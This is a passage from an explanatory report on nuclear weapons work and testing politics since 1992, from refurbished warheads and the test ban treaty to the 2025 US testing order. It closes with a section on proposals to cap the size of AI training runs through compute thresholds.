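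| Programme | What it involves | Basis in tested designs | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76-1 | Refurbished submarine missile warhead | W76 | Complete |
| W88 Alt 370 | Refurbished submarine missile warhead | W88 | Last one finished in December 2025 |
| B61-12 | Refurbished bomb with a guided tail | Earlier B61 bombs | Production ended in December 2024 |
| W80-4 | Refurbished warhead for a new cruise missile | W80 | First complete warhead due in 2027 |
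| W76-2 | Modified to give a much lower yield | W76 | In service |
| B61-13 | Modified to give a higher yield than the B61-12 | Earlier B61 bombs | In production |
| W87-1 | Modified warhead with newly made pits | W87 | First one due in the early 2030s |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead | New warhead | Close to a tested design | Cancelled |
| W93 | New warhead | Components from fielded or tested designs | In engineering development |

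Even refurbishment can improve a weapon's military performance. The B61-12's guided tail makes it more accurate than the bombs it replaces, so it can destroy many of the same targets with a smaller explosion. The United States made an earlier version, the B61-11, by putting an existing B61 into a hardened casing so that it could penetrate the ground before exploding. It entered service without a nuclear test in 1997, a year after Clinton signed the treaty.

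The first Trump administration ordered the W76-2, a lower-yield version of the W76 warhead, in 2018, and it went to sea about two years later. Published estimates put its yield at 5 to 8 kilotons, compared with about 100 for the original W76. Defense Daily reports that the B61-13, a high-yield bomb, will replace the older B61-7, and analysts expect it to match the B61-7's yield of roughly 360 kilotons. Williams says it gives the president more options against hardened targets and targets spread over a large area. The first B61-13 was completed in May 2025, and the NNSA (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had finished making one of the bomb's main nuclear components seven months early. American laboratories had tested both the B61 family and the W76 before 1992, so designers had data to draw on.

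The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the first serious attempt at a newer design. Supporters in the mid-2000s argued that a warhead designed with larger margins would be easier to maintain and would make a return to testing less likely. In 2007 officials chose Livermore's proposal, partly because it was closer to a tested design. Congress then refused to fund the program, and the Obama administration ended it in 2009. JASON's findings on plutonium had removed one of the main reasons for replacing existing weapons, and Congress doubted the military need. The cancellation therefore does not show that designers could not certify a new warhead without testing.

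The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, is the main current example of weapons work without explosive tests. The Navy calls the warhead and its re-entry vehicle the first such programme begun in nearly four decades. In September 2026 it said the programme had entered engineering and manufacturing development, the stage at which engineers complete the production design (Seapower, *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development*, 2026). Production should begin in the mid-2030s. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports a 2027 budget request of $1.1 billion, up from $807 million.

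According to an official fact sheet summarised in GSMinfo's *США перевели програму нової ядерної боєголовки W93 на наступний етап*, the main nuclear components of the W93 warhead will follow designs already in service or previously tested, and the warhead will need no new explosive tests. Only people with access to secret information can judge how closely the components match those earlier designs. A new combination of familiar components also leaves some uncertainty that a copy of an old warhead would not.

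More unusual weapons may follow. Williams described a team, set up in 2025, that aims to demonstrate novel systems within two years and deliver usable ones within another two. His agency is also studying better ways to destroy deeply buried targets. These projects may only rearrange proven nuclear components, as weapons work has generally done since 1992. If they need components outside the test record, the laboratories will have to decide how far they are prepared to rely on simulation.

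### Russia and China

Since its last test in 1990, Russia has deployed new land- and submarine-based missiles and a glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target. It is also developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. These are mostly new ways to deliver a warhead. After 715 tests, Russian designers probably have suitable warheads to adapt, and Russia has long rebuilt its warheads instead of keeping the same ones for decades.

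China is expanding its arsenal fastest, though it conducted far fewer tests, 45 in all. Williams cites a Pentagon projection that the arsenal could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. China's last tests, up to 1996, seem to have given it warhead designs small enough for modern missiles, and it has since built many more missiles and warheads. It may have modified these designs, but nobody outside China knows how much.

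Neither Russia nor China has held a known full-scale test in this period. The United States accuses both of conducting small secret explosions, though the public evidence is weak. If the accusations are true, some of the Russian and Chinese work depended on tests that the zero-yield standard forbids, and their progress is weaker evidence of what a state can do while observing a complete ban.

### States with short test records

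India, Pakistan and North Korea show more clearly what a state can do with few tests. The table includes China for comparison. The test counts are from the Arms Control Association, and the stockpile figures are SIPRI's estimates for January of each year.

| Country | Tests | Last test | Warheads, 2015 | Warheads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 45 | 1996 | About 260 | About 600 |
| India | 3 | 1998 | 90 to 110 | About 180 |
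| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | 100 to 120 | About 170 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 | 6 to 8 | About 50 |

All four stockpiles grew, three of them without any tests during those years. A country that trusts one design can keep making copies for as long as it has fissile material.

The quality of India's and Pakistan's weapons is uncertain. India announced that it had exploded a thermonuclear device and two smaller devices on 11 May 1998, with a total yield of nearly 60 kilotons. The U.S. Geological Survey measured a magnitude of 5.2, which the formula for Semipalatinsk converts to about 10 kilotons. India replied that its rock was different and that waves from nearly simultaneous explosions could partly cancel out. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped to direct the tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield. Indian officials rejected this. Another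 test would easily settle the dispute, but India has not held one. Pakistan's announced yields also exceed most seismic estimates.

North Korea went much further, raising its yields from less than a kiloton to roughly 120 kilotons over six tests. It said the last device was a hydrogen bomb, but outsiders have not confirmed the design or whether the device would fit on a missile. Even so, a determined state may need far fewer tests than the nuclear powers held during the Cold War, although North Korea still needed explosions and could not hide them.

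The National Academy of Sciences set out in 2002 what states could plausibly achieve with tests of different sizes. Its table, which the Arms Control Association reprints, is shortened below.

| Largest test | State with little experience | State with much experience |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical experiments only | Simple, bulky fission weapons | The same, with limited insight into more advanced fission designs |
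| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Somewhat lighter and more efficient fission weapons | Proof of small fission weapons; partial development of primaries |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Eventually, some primaries and low-yield thermonuclear weapons | Full development of some primaries and low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 20 kilotons | Eventually, full thermonuclear weapons | New kinds of thermonuclear weapon |

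The academy thought that a state could conceal tests in the second row in some circumstances, but was unlikely to be able to conceal those in the third. If so, the ban restricts inexperienced states most, because it keeps them from developing compact thermonuclear weapons. Experienced states already have such weapons, so the ban mainly keeps them from developing very different replacements.

### Does the ban freeze designs?

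Supporters of the ban argue that it limits the quality of weapons, which other treaties do not. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* contrasts the ban with New START, which capped the number of deployed American and Russian warheads until it expired in February 2026. The National Research Council judged that even experienced states would need several multi-kiloton tests to go beyond the tested range.

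This also gives the United States a self-interested reason to support the ban. Several experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if Washington resumed testing, other countries would follow and catch up in knowledge. A ban that comes after the United States has held more than 1,000 tests preserves much of its advantage. India objected to the treaty in 1996 partly because of this inequality.

The American record since 1992 fits this view fairly well. No weapon in service is known to have nuclear components outside the tested range. But the ban may not be the only reason. Designs were approaching physical limits by the 1980s, the Cold War had ended, and Congress stopped the one replacement warhead that came close to development. Designers might have produced few radically new warheads after 1992 even if they had been allowed to test.

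### Does it erode skill?

Opponents reply that the ban harms the weapons laboratories of the states that observe it without stopping the growth of arsenals and delivery systems. Martz (2014), a paper from Los Alamos, explains that designers lost both the tests that had shown whether their judgement was right and the steady work of designing and producing new weapons, which had trained their successors. A designer who was 30 at the last American test was about 64 by 2026.

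The best-known statement of this idea is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not written down and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can pass on in documents and computer files.

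They argue that designing a nuclear weapon requires tacit knowledge as well as physics. That knowledge exists only in people, who pass it on by working with their successors. If design stops for long enough, the knowledge is lost when those people die, and anyone who starts again must partly reinvent the weapon. To that extent, they conclude, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

Their evidence comes from history and from interviews with designers. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Trinity bomb in June 1945, yet Soviet scientists needed four years to build a copy. Britain took longer to build a bomb than the original project had, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by the two researchers, adds that American designers insisted computer codes could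 not replace human judgement. It puts the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and falling.

The delay does not measure the difficulty of design alone, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, which took years. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem in the Soviet case. An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests that novices can design a bomb. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from published information, and its experts judged that the result would probably have worked. The physicists never had to build it, though, and much of the tacit knowledge is about building. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

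A more recent objection is that stewardship has made some tacit knowledge explicit. Scientists who must explain why a warhead works without testing it have to write down assumptions that earlier designers could leave to experience. Adams's remark that they understand the weapons better than before supports this. But scientists may get better at understanding existing designs while losing skill at inventing new ones. The W93 gives American designers some practice again, though within familiar limits.

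MacKenzie and Spinardi see the loss of skill as a route to lasting disarmament, while the laboratories see it as a danger. In the United States it has become an argument for new warhead programmes, which preserve skill by keeping designers at work. If that argument succeeds, a test ban gives governments another reason to fund the weapons development it was meant to slow.

### What evidence would decide

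Growing arsenals are weak evidence for either side of the dispute, because the ban never limited numbers and both sides expect growth. A better check would be for the laboratories to ask designers trained since 1992 to predict the results of old tests that nobody had used to adjust the codes, covering both ordinary and unusual designs. Poor predictions for ordinary designs would suggest that skill had eroded. If predictions were good for ordinary designs but poor for unusual ones, the freeze would be real and the existing stockpile safe. Good predictions for both would mean that the ban restricts an experienced state much less than its supporters hope. The results would probably be secret.

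Laser fusion offers a partial public check on how reliable simulations are outside the range of past tests. Simulations at Livermore predicted that its laser facility would achieve ignition by about 2012, but it took ten years longer. The scientists had little earlier data for the conditions involved, and they reached ignition through repeated experiments. This supports the view that simulations become unreliable outside the tested range, although fusion capsules are sensitive to tiny flaws in ways that warheads may not be.

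The W93 will provide more evidence. If it takes much longer than comparable warheads did before 1992, a loss of design skill could be one cause. But the United States also let its factories for pits, uranium and other materials decline, which could explain a delay on its own. It would be more informative to see whether the designers keep to proven components through to production or accept larger departures from them.

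The most useful evidence about Russia and China would come from their test sites. If neutron measurements showed that their experiments had stayed subcritical, their new forces would be a clear example of modernisation under a complete ban. Proof of secret explosions would suggest that their designers still thought some tests were worth a serious political risk.

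## A treaty not in force and a voluntary halt in dispute, 1996–2026

Chernenko reports that by November 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification Article XIV requires have not ratified it. The treaties in force allow the United States and Russia to conduct underground tests of up to 150 kilotons. Both refrain because of national halts, which each government declared and can end on its own.

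The halts have held unusually well. States conducted about 40 tests a year in the 51 years before the treaty opened for signature. In the 30 years since, the Arms Control Association counts ten: two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea. But the United States accuses Russia and China of secretly conducting small explosions, and in October 2025 President Trump ordered a return to testing.

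### The Senate vote of October 1999

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until the Senate had dealt with changes to a missile defence treaty and with the Kyoto climate agreement, both of which he opposed. Democrats complained about the delay for two years. Meanwhile, Senator Jon Kyl quietly gathered more than the 34 votes needed to block the treaty. At the end of September 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote within two weeks, and the Democrats accepted.

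Most of the hearings took place in a single week. When supporters saw that they would lose, Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators from both parties signed a letter supporting this. The Senate could change the agreed timetable only if no member objected, but a few Republicans objected. The treaty needed 67 votes. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, with one voting "present".

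The letter suggests that many senators did not want to reject the treaty outright. Haste and party tactics therefore affected the result, but they probably did not decide it, since supporters were 19 votes short. The Senate also had an easier choice in 1963, because the treaty it approved then let the laboratories keep testing underground.

Opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban. Construction of the monitoring network had barely begun, and newspapers reported just before the vote that the CIA could not reliably monitor very small Russian explosions. The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion, so Russia might conduct experiments that the United States considered banned.

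The other main objection was that warheads might become unreliable. The directors of the three weapons laboratories told senators they had confidence in the existing stockpile. They could not guarantee that stewardship would preserve it, because stewardship's main tools were years from completion. Six former defense secretaries opposed a permanent ban, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and four of his predecessors supported the treaty with Clinton's safeguards.

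Later evidence has weakened the objection about reliability much more than the one about verification. Every annual assessment has found the deployed stockpile safe and effective without explosive tests, and plutonium has been found to age slowly. A senator who voted no because stewardship was unproven would now struggle to defend that reason, at least for existing designs.

Monitoring has improved too, and the network can detect an explosion of 500 tons anywhere. But Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told Chernenko that the network will never register explosions with yields close to zero, because it wasn't designed to. The objection about differing definitions has held up best, since the United States now accuses Russia and China of applying a different definition from its own. The treaty's remedy for such suspicions is on-site inspection, which is available only once the treaty is in force.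 The Senate's vote therefore helped to preserve the problem that opponents had cited, although American ratification alone would not have brought the treaty into force.

No president has asked the Senate to vote again, though Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification. Kimball (2025) writes in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the Trump administration has declared it will not seek the Senate's approval.

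### The nine missing states

Ratifications among the 44 states rose to 36 with Indonesia's in 2012, then fell to 35 when Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The reasons in the table are partly inferred, because governments do not always explain why they have not ratified. China, for example, says it supports the treaty.

| State | Status | Main reasons for holding out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | The Senate's vote of 1999; no administration since has tried again |
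| China | Signed | Appears to be waiting for the United States, and may want to keep its options open while its arsenal grows |
| Russia | Signed, ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 | Wants the same status as the United States |
| India | Not signed | Objects to the privileges of the recognised nuclear states and wants to keep the option to test |
| Pakistan | Not signed | Will not join before India |
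| North Korea | Not signed | Does not want to limit its weapons programme |
| Israel | Signed | Fears abuse of inspections and wants equal standing in the treaty's regional group |
| Egypt | Signed | Objects that Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Iran | Signed | Objects to Israel's place in the regional group and to the lack of a disarmament timetable |

Most of the decisions on ratification are linked within three groups of states that watch one another: the United States, China and Russia; India and Pakistan; and Israel, Egypt and Iran. North Korea's decision is largely separate. In April 2026 Floyd suggested that China, Russia and the United States should ratify together, AP reported. This would remove each one's excuse for waiting and put pressure on the other six states, but those six would still have to ratify, and some have regional disputes that the great powers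 have failed to settle for decades.

The treaty cannot enter into force until nine specific states ratify it, so ratifications by other countries do not bring that closer. Tonga ratified in July 2026, and Floyd expects the number of signatories to pass 190. He argues that this makes the ban almost universal. Such wide support helps to isolate a state that tests.

### What a signature obliges a state to do

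Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law. After the Senate's vote in 1999, the Clinton administration told other governments that it would still respect its signature.

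A signatory does not have to carry out every provision of the treaty, such as admitting inspectors. Whether it may test depends on whether a test would defeat the treaty's purpose. In 2016 the five recognised nuclear states jointly stated that a nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion would defeat that purpose.

International law generally expects signatories not to defeat the treaty's purpose, as Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues (2025) write in *Tried and tested*, a European Leadership Network paper. Giacomo (2025) overstates this obligation in *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, describing signatories as legally bound to observe the treaty.

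Governments have at least two ways around even this duty. A signatory can announce that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 in a letter about the International Criminal Court. A lawyer could argue that refusing to ask the Senate for approval shows the same intention, though it is weaker than such a letter. States that have ratified a treaty must respect its purpose only if its entry into force "is not unduly delayed", and Britain or France could argue that 30 years is an undue delay.

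The law is also least helpful for the explosions now in dispute. A test of several kilotons would plainly defeat the treaty's purpose, but a government challenged over an experiment that releases as much energy as a few grams of explosive could reply that the treaty does not define an explosion.

American law no longer prevents testing either. The ban in the 1992 law was to end if another state tested, and India did so in May 1998. Since then, the American halt has depended on each president's decision.

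### Accusations and a withdrawn ratification

In 2019 the United States began saying publicly that Russia and China might not be observing a complete halt to nuclear testing. The State Department concluded that some Russian activities had not met the American zero-yield standard. It also said that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

The accusation relies on the American zero-yield standard. Britain and France also apply that standard to their own halts, but Russia and China have never published an equally exact definition of theirs. A small Russian explosion would fail the American standard, but Moscow might not think it had broken its word. The State Department replied, reasonably, that a state with a looser interpretation could gradually gain an advantage over a stricter one, especially if it kept its experiments secret. Russia has made similar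 accusations against the United States, according to Ajudeonu and colleagues.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in November 2023. Its officials said they wanted to restore parity with the United States, which had never ratified. The collapse of relations with Washington over the war in Ukraine better explains the timing, because Russia had accepted the disparity since ratifying in 2000.

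Russia's withdrawal of its ratification changed little in practice. Russia remains a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did. In December 2023, a month after withdrawing, it completed the last of its 32 monitoring facilities, and it still sends their data to Vienna. The political loss was larger, because Russia had been the only one of the three biggest nuclear powers to ratify, and its example had put some pressure on the other two.

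### The order of 30 October 2025

President Trump announced on social media on 30 October 2025 that he had told the Defense Department, which his administration calls the "Department of War", to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He posted the announcement minutes before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. The NNSA, which is responsible for warhead tests, is part of the Energy Department, not the Defense Department.

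Trump's stated reason was other countries' testing. That month Russia had announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, but the test involved no nuclear explosion. He also said that North Korea was constantly testing, although its last nuclear test was in 2017. Officials then gave inconsistent explanations. CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* (2025) reports several of them.

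| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Trump, in a television interview | Russia and China test secretly underground, and the United States should test as well |
| Chris Wright, the energy secretary, on 2 November | The tests are "system tests" without nuclear explosions |
| A senior White House official | Trump was being "purposefully vague" |
| Another administration official | Trump wanted more tests of missiles that can carry nuclear weapons |
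| A spokesman for the Energy Department | The administration is exploring all options for expanding nuclear testing |

The phrase "on an equal basis" fits very small explosions best, because the United States accuses its rivals of conducting those. An American official supported this reading at a CTBTO meeting by citing the accusations made since 2019 to defend the order. Wright's statement rules this reading out, at least for now. The vagueness, if deliberate, may have been meant to worry Moscow and Beijing, but it also left the NNSA without a clear instruction.

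According to CNN, Wright, NNSA head Brandon Williams and laboratory officials planned to tell the White House that explosive tests were not tenable. The Energy Department disputed that they would try to dissuade Trump. The NNSA estimated in a memorandum that getting useful scientific data would take at least 36 months, and longer if opponents went to court. Nevada's government might also resist. Dina Titus, a member of Congress from the state, promised legislation to stop any test. Williams had told Congress earlier in 2025 that he "would not advise testing". By January 2026, according to *NNSA’s Williams* (Salem, 2026), he was saying it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president on the matter.

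President Putin asked his officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests, but his spokesman said that he had not ordered preparations to begin. Late in 2025 the United States voted for the first time against a UN General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty, and it was the only country to do so. The vote had no legal effect on the American signature, but it made it harder to say that the United States supported the ban and had merely failed to ratify it.

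### From the accusation of 2026 to the plan for 2028

On 6 February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. Public seismic data can neither confirm nor rule out the explosion. Five days after the accusation, David Beck, who runs the NNSA's warhead programmes, sent the laboratories and factories a list of objectives for the end of 2028. Salem (2026) reports in *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity by end of 2028* that one objective was to carry out the president's directive on "the testing of the U.S. nuclear deterrent". The sites had until 7 March to write plans for each objective.

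The memorandum does not necessarily mean that a nuclear explosion is coming. It repeats the president's instruction without explaining it, and testing the "deterrent" could mean flying missiles or carrying out more subcritical experiments. The NNSA's request for the 2027 financial year has no separate item for nuclear tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026), but it supports a longer programme of flight tests. The end of 2028 is also less than 35 months after the date of the memorandum, slightly short of the 36 that the agency had given as the minimum for useful data. A simple explosion for political effect would take much less time.

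American officials have since spoken more directly about nuclear explosions. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told a military symposium in Omaha that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. He presented these preparations as compatible with arms control.

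CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (2026) reported in October that the US and Chinese governments had informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. Chinese officials suggested the visits, according to one source, and the United States would consider including test sites. Such visits could reduce suspicion about Lop Nur. But the talks were preliminary, and China still refuses negotiations that could limit its nuclear build-up.

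In November 2026 Floyd warned that a test by any major nuclear power could start a "domino effect", with some states resuming tests and others holding their first. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, called on nuclear states to strictly observe their halts. He thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing and said Russia would answer any foreign test with proportionate countermeasures, according to the Romanian news site Digi24.

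On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of that date, the United States had conducted no nuclear test since the 2025 order.

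### The case for resuming tests

The administration's best argument is that a ban only one side observes is unfair to that side. If Russia and China secretly set off small nuclear explosions while the United States sets off none, their designers can learn things that American designers cannot. Threatening to match their tests might also persuade them to accept checks at their test sites, which would explain how Yeaw could link test preparations to arms control.

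This depends on whether the explosions took place and whether they matter. The public evidence doesn't settle whether they took place. JASON thought such small tests were of little use to the United States, though China might learn more from them. This gives good reason to worry about secret Chinese tests, but little reason for the United States to hold similar ones.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, makes a different case in Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how well modern electronics would survive a nuclear explosion, because engineers based their models on transistors thousands of times larger than those in a phone. He says he cannot be sure his own products would survive, even if they follow the official guidelines. His company sells weapons, so he has an interest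 in how the government sets those guidelines, but the gap in knowledge he describes is plausible.

Resuming underground tests would only partly fill this gap. Luckey gives the example of a Chinese nuclear explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse disables equipment across the Korean peninsula. A tunnel test cannot reproduce effects over such a large area, and a test in space would break the 1963 treaty. Engineers can also use machines that produce electromagnetic pulses without a nuclear explosion, but these cannot test a whole power grid at once. Luckey also exaggerates the old programme. He says almost every test included rows of vehicles and other equipment, but the official record lists weapons effects as the main purpose of fewer than one in ten detonations.

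New weapons could eventually provide a stronger technical reason to test. The NNSA memorandum calls for at least two novel weapon systems to move into production by the end of 2028, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group that published an account of it. The memorandum also calls for using simulation and AI to shorten design work by at least 30%. If the new designs differ greatly from tested ones, simulation will become less reliable just as the agency depends on it more. But so far officials have said that the W93, the main new warhead, needs no explosive test.

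### The case against

The best argument against resuming tests is that rivals with much shorter test records would gain more than the United States, as the experts quoted by Losey said. Ajudeonu and colleagues think Russia would also gain little, and that the main beneficiaries would be states still trying to improve their first designs.

This argument holds even if the accusations against China are true. A few secret explosions of hundreds of tons would help Chinese designers much less than an open series of multi-kiloton tests, so the halt would still deny them the tests most useful to them. Kimball (2026), in *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, also argues that evidence of a Chinese test would call for better detection, not an American test.

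Kimball goes further and says that American tests at any yield would set off a chain reaction of testing around the world. A large announced test likely would, since Russia has promised to respond. A tiny experiment that Washington kept secret or described as something else is less certain to do so. The American experiments of 1960 provoked no reaction because nobody outside the government knew about them. But if the aim was to put pressure on China, secrecy would defeat much of the purpose.

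The case against resuming tests is weaker in the long run because it assumes that the United States will remain satisfied with weapons close to its old designs, for which data from past tests is enough. A government that wanted very different weapons, or lost confidence in an important warhead, would have to weigh its own gains from testing against those of its rivals.

### Why the halt has lasted

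The halt that began in 1958 lasted 34 months, while the United States has now gone 34 years without a nuclear explosive test. There are four common explanations for why the current halt has lasted longer, and the record supports some better than others.

**Substitutes for testing** have made it easier for experienced states to do without explosions. In 1958, designs were still changing fast and computer codes were poor. By the 1990s, designs were approaching physical limits, and the laboratories could study old warheads in other ways. But the American halt began in 1992, before the stewardship programme existed, so substitutes better explain why the halt lasted than why it began. They also don't explain well why India and Pakistan stopped in 1998, after very few tests and without anything like the American laboratories. India did not test again even after one of the scientists involved said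 in 2009 that its thermonuclear device had underperformed.

Monitoring matters less than its supporters often suggest. The Soviet Union announced the end of the earlier halt on the radio, so even a perfect detection network would not have saved it. Better monitoring does prevent states from secretly holding large tests while claiming to observe the halt, and it limits the fear of such tests, which was strong in Washington in 1961. It does not provide that reassurance in the present dispute, which is about explosions too small for the network to identify.

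Reputation has some effect on whether countries test. The UN Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, several governments imposed sanctions, and both countries soon declared a halt to testing. India later gained access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology partly because it promised not to test, so it could lose this trade if it tested again. Yet sanctions did not stop North Korea from testing six times, and bad publicity did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests in 1961, on the day that leaders of non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade.

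**Relative gains** explain American restraint well, but at first sight they make Chinese restraint puzzling. If China would benefit most from a new round of testing, it should want to start one. A simple model shows why it might wait. Let *V* be the value a government expects from testing, *C* the political cost of being the first to test, and *L* the harm from the tests that rivals hold in response. The government will test first only if

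*V* > *C* + *L*

Once a rival has tested, the political cost of following drops to a smaller amount *c*, and the government can no longer avoid *L* by holding back. It will then test if

*V* > *c*

If, using invented numbers, *V* is 4, *C* is 3, *L* is 3 and *c* is 1, the government will not test first, because 4 is less than 6, but it will follow a rival, because 4 is more than 1. Several governments may be in this position. The Russian promise to test only if the United States does so first fits this pattern, as does Floyd's warning about dominoes.

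The model also fits the failure of the earlier halt. In 1961, *V* was high for the Soviet Union because its designers had large new weapons to try. *L* was fairly low because the United States needed nearly eight months to begin testing in the atmosphere. The political cost was real but not high enough to prevent Soviet testing. Since the 1990s, *V* has been low for the United States and probably for Russia. *C* has risen as more states have joined the treaty, and *L* is high for the United States because its rivals have so much to learn from testing.

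The low value (*V*) of testing to experienced states and the high cost (*C*) of going first therefore explain the long halt better than monitoring does. But work on unusual new warheads could raise *V*. Accusations of secret testing can lower *C*, because a government that persuades others that its rivals have already tested can present its own test as a response. The American accusations may be sincere and even correct, but they make a first open test easier to justify.

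## Proposals to cap AI training runs, 2023–2026

People who want to slow AI development could try to restrict finished models, their uses, or the computation that produces them. Many have chosen the computation, and some have drafted treaties that would ban training runs above a fixed size. No government had adopted such a ban by early December 2026, but two leading AI companies had each temporarily halted some of their own training.

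### What a training run is

The model behind a system such as ChatGPT is a set of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a question into an answer. In a training run, computers process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's results. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model general abilities, and post-training then refines them. Inference is the use of a finished model. A frontier training run aims to produce one of the most capable models of its time.

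The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. The time it takes is

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *r* × *u*)

where *C* is the size of the run in FLOP and *n* the number of chips. Each chip can perform *r* operations a second, and *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. The H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of these chips would need about a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP and two years for one of 10^24. A data centre with 10,000 of them could finish the larger run in about 28 hours.

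Training is easier to restrict than inference because it needs far more hardware in one place. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Few companies can supply those chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds a machine essential to making them. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they are so big and use so much electricity.

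Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they propose limiting training computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Earlier proposals and the European threshold

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter did not state the limit in FLOP, and the leading laboratories continued training.

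That November, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a model treaty based on a compute threshold, a limit in FLOP. Governments would agree on a threshold and ban the development of any AI system above it. They would also prepare for emergencies, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. The later draft by Scher and colleagues has the same core but much more detailed rules on finding chips and restricting research.

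Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties, which have applied since August 2025, make large training runs more expensive but do not limit their size.

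### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect the halt might have to last for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto.

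The table compares the draft's thresholds with the European one. The last column assumes 16 H100 chips working at half speed.

| Size of run | Rule | Consequence | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Draft agreement | Needs approval and monitoring | 1 week |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Draft agreement | Ban on post-training | 10 weeks |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Draft agreement | Ban on all training | 2 years |
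| Above 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Duties for the developer | 20 years |

The ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that companies had already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave a margin for better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability.

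The separate limit on post-training deals mainly with models that already exist. Many developers have published their models' weights, so governments could not recall every copy. They could still prevent anyone from improving these models through extensive further training.

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, and either side could refuse. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as training self-driving cars or medical systems, even above 10^24 FLOP.

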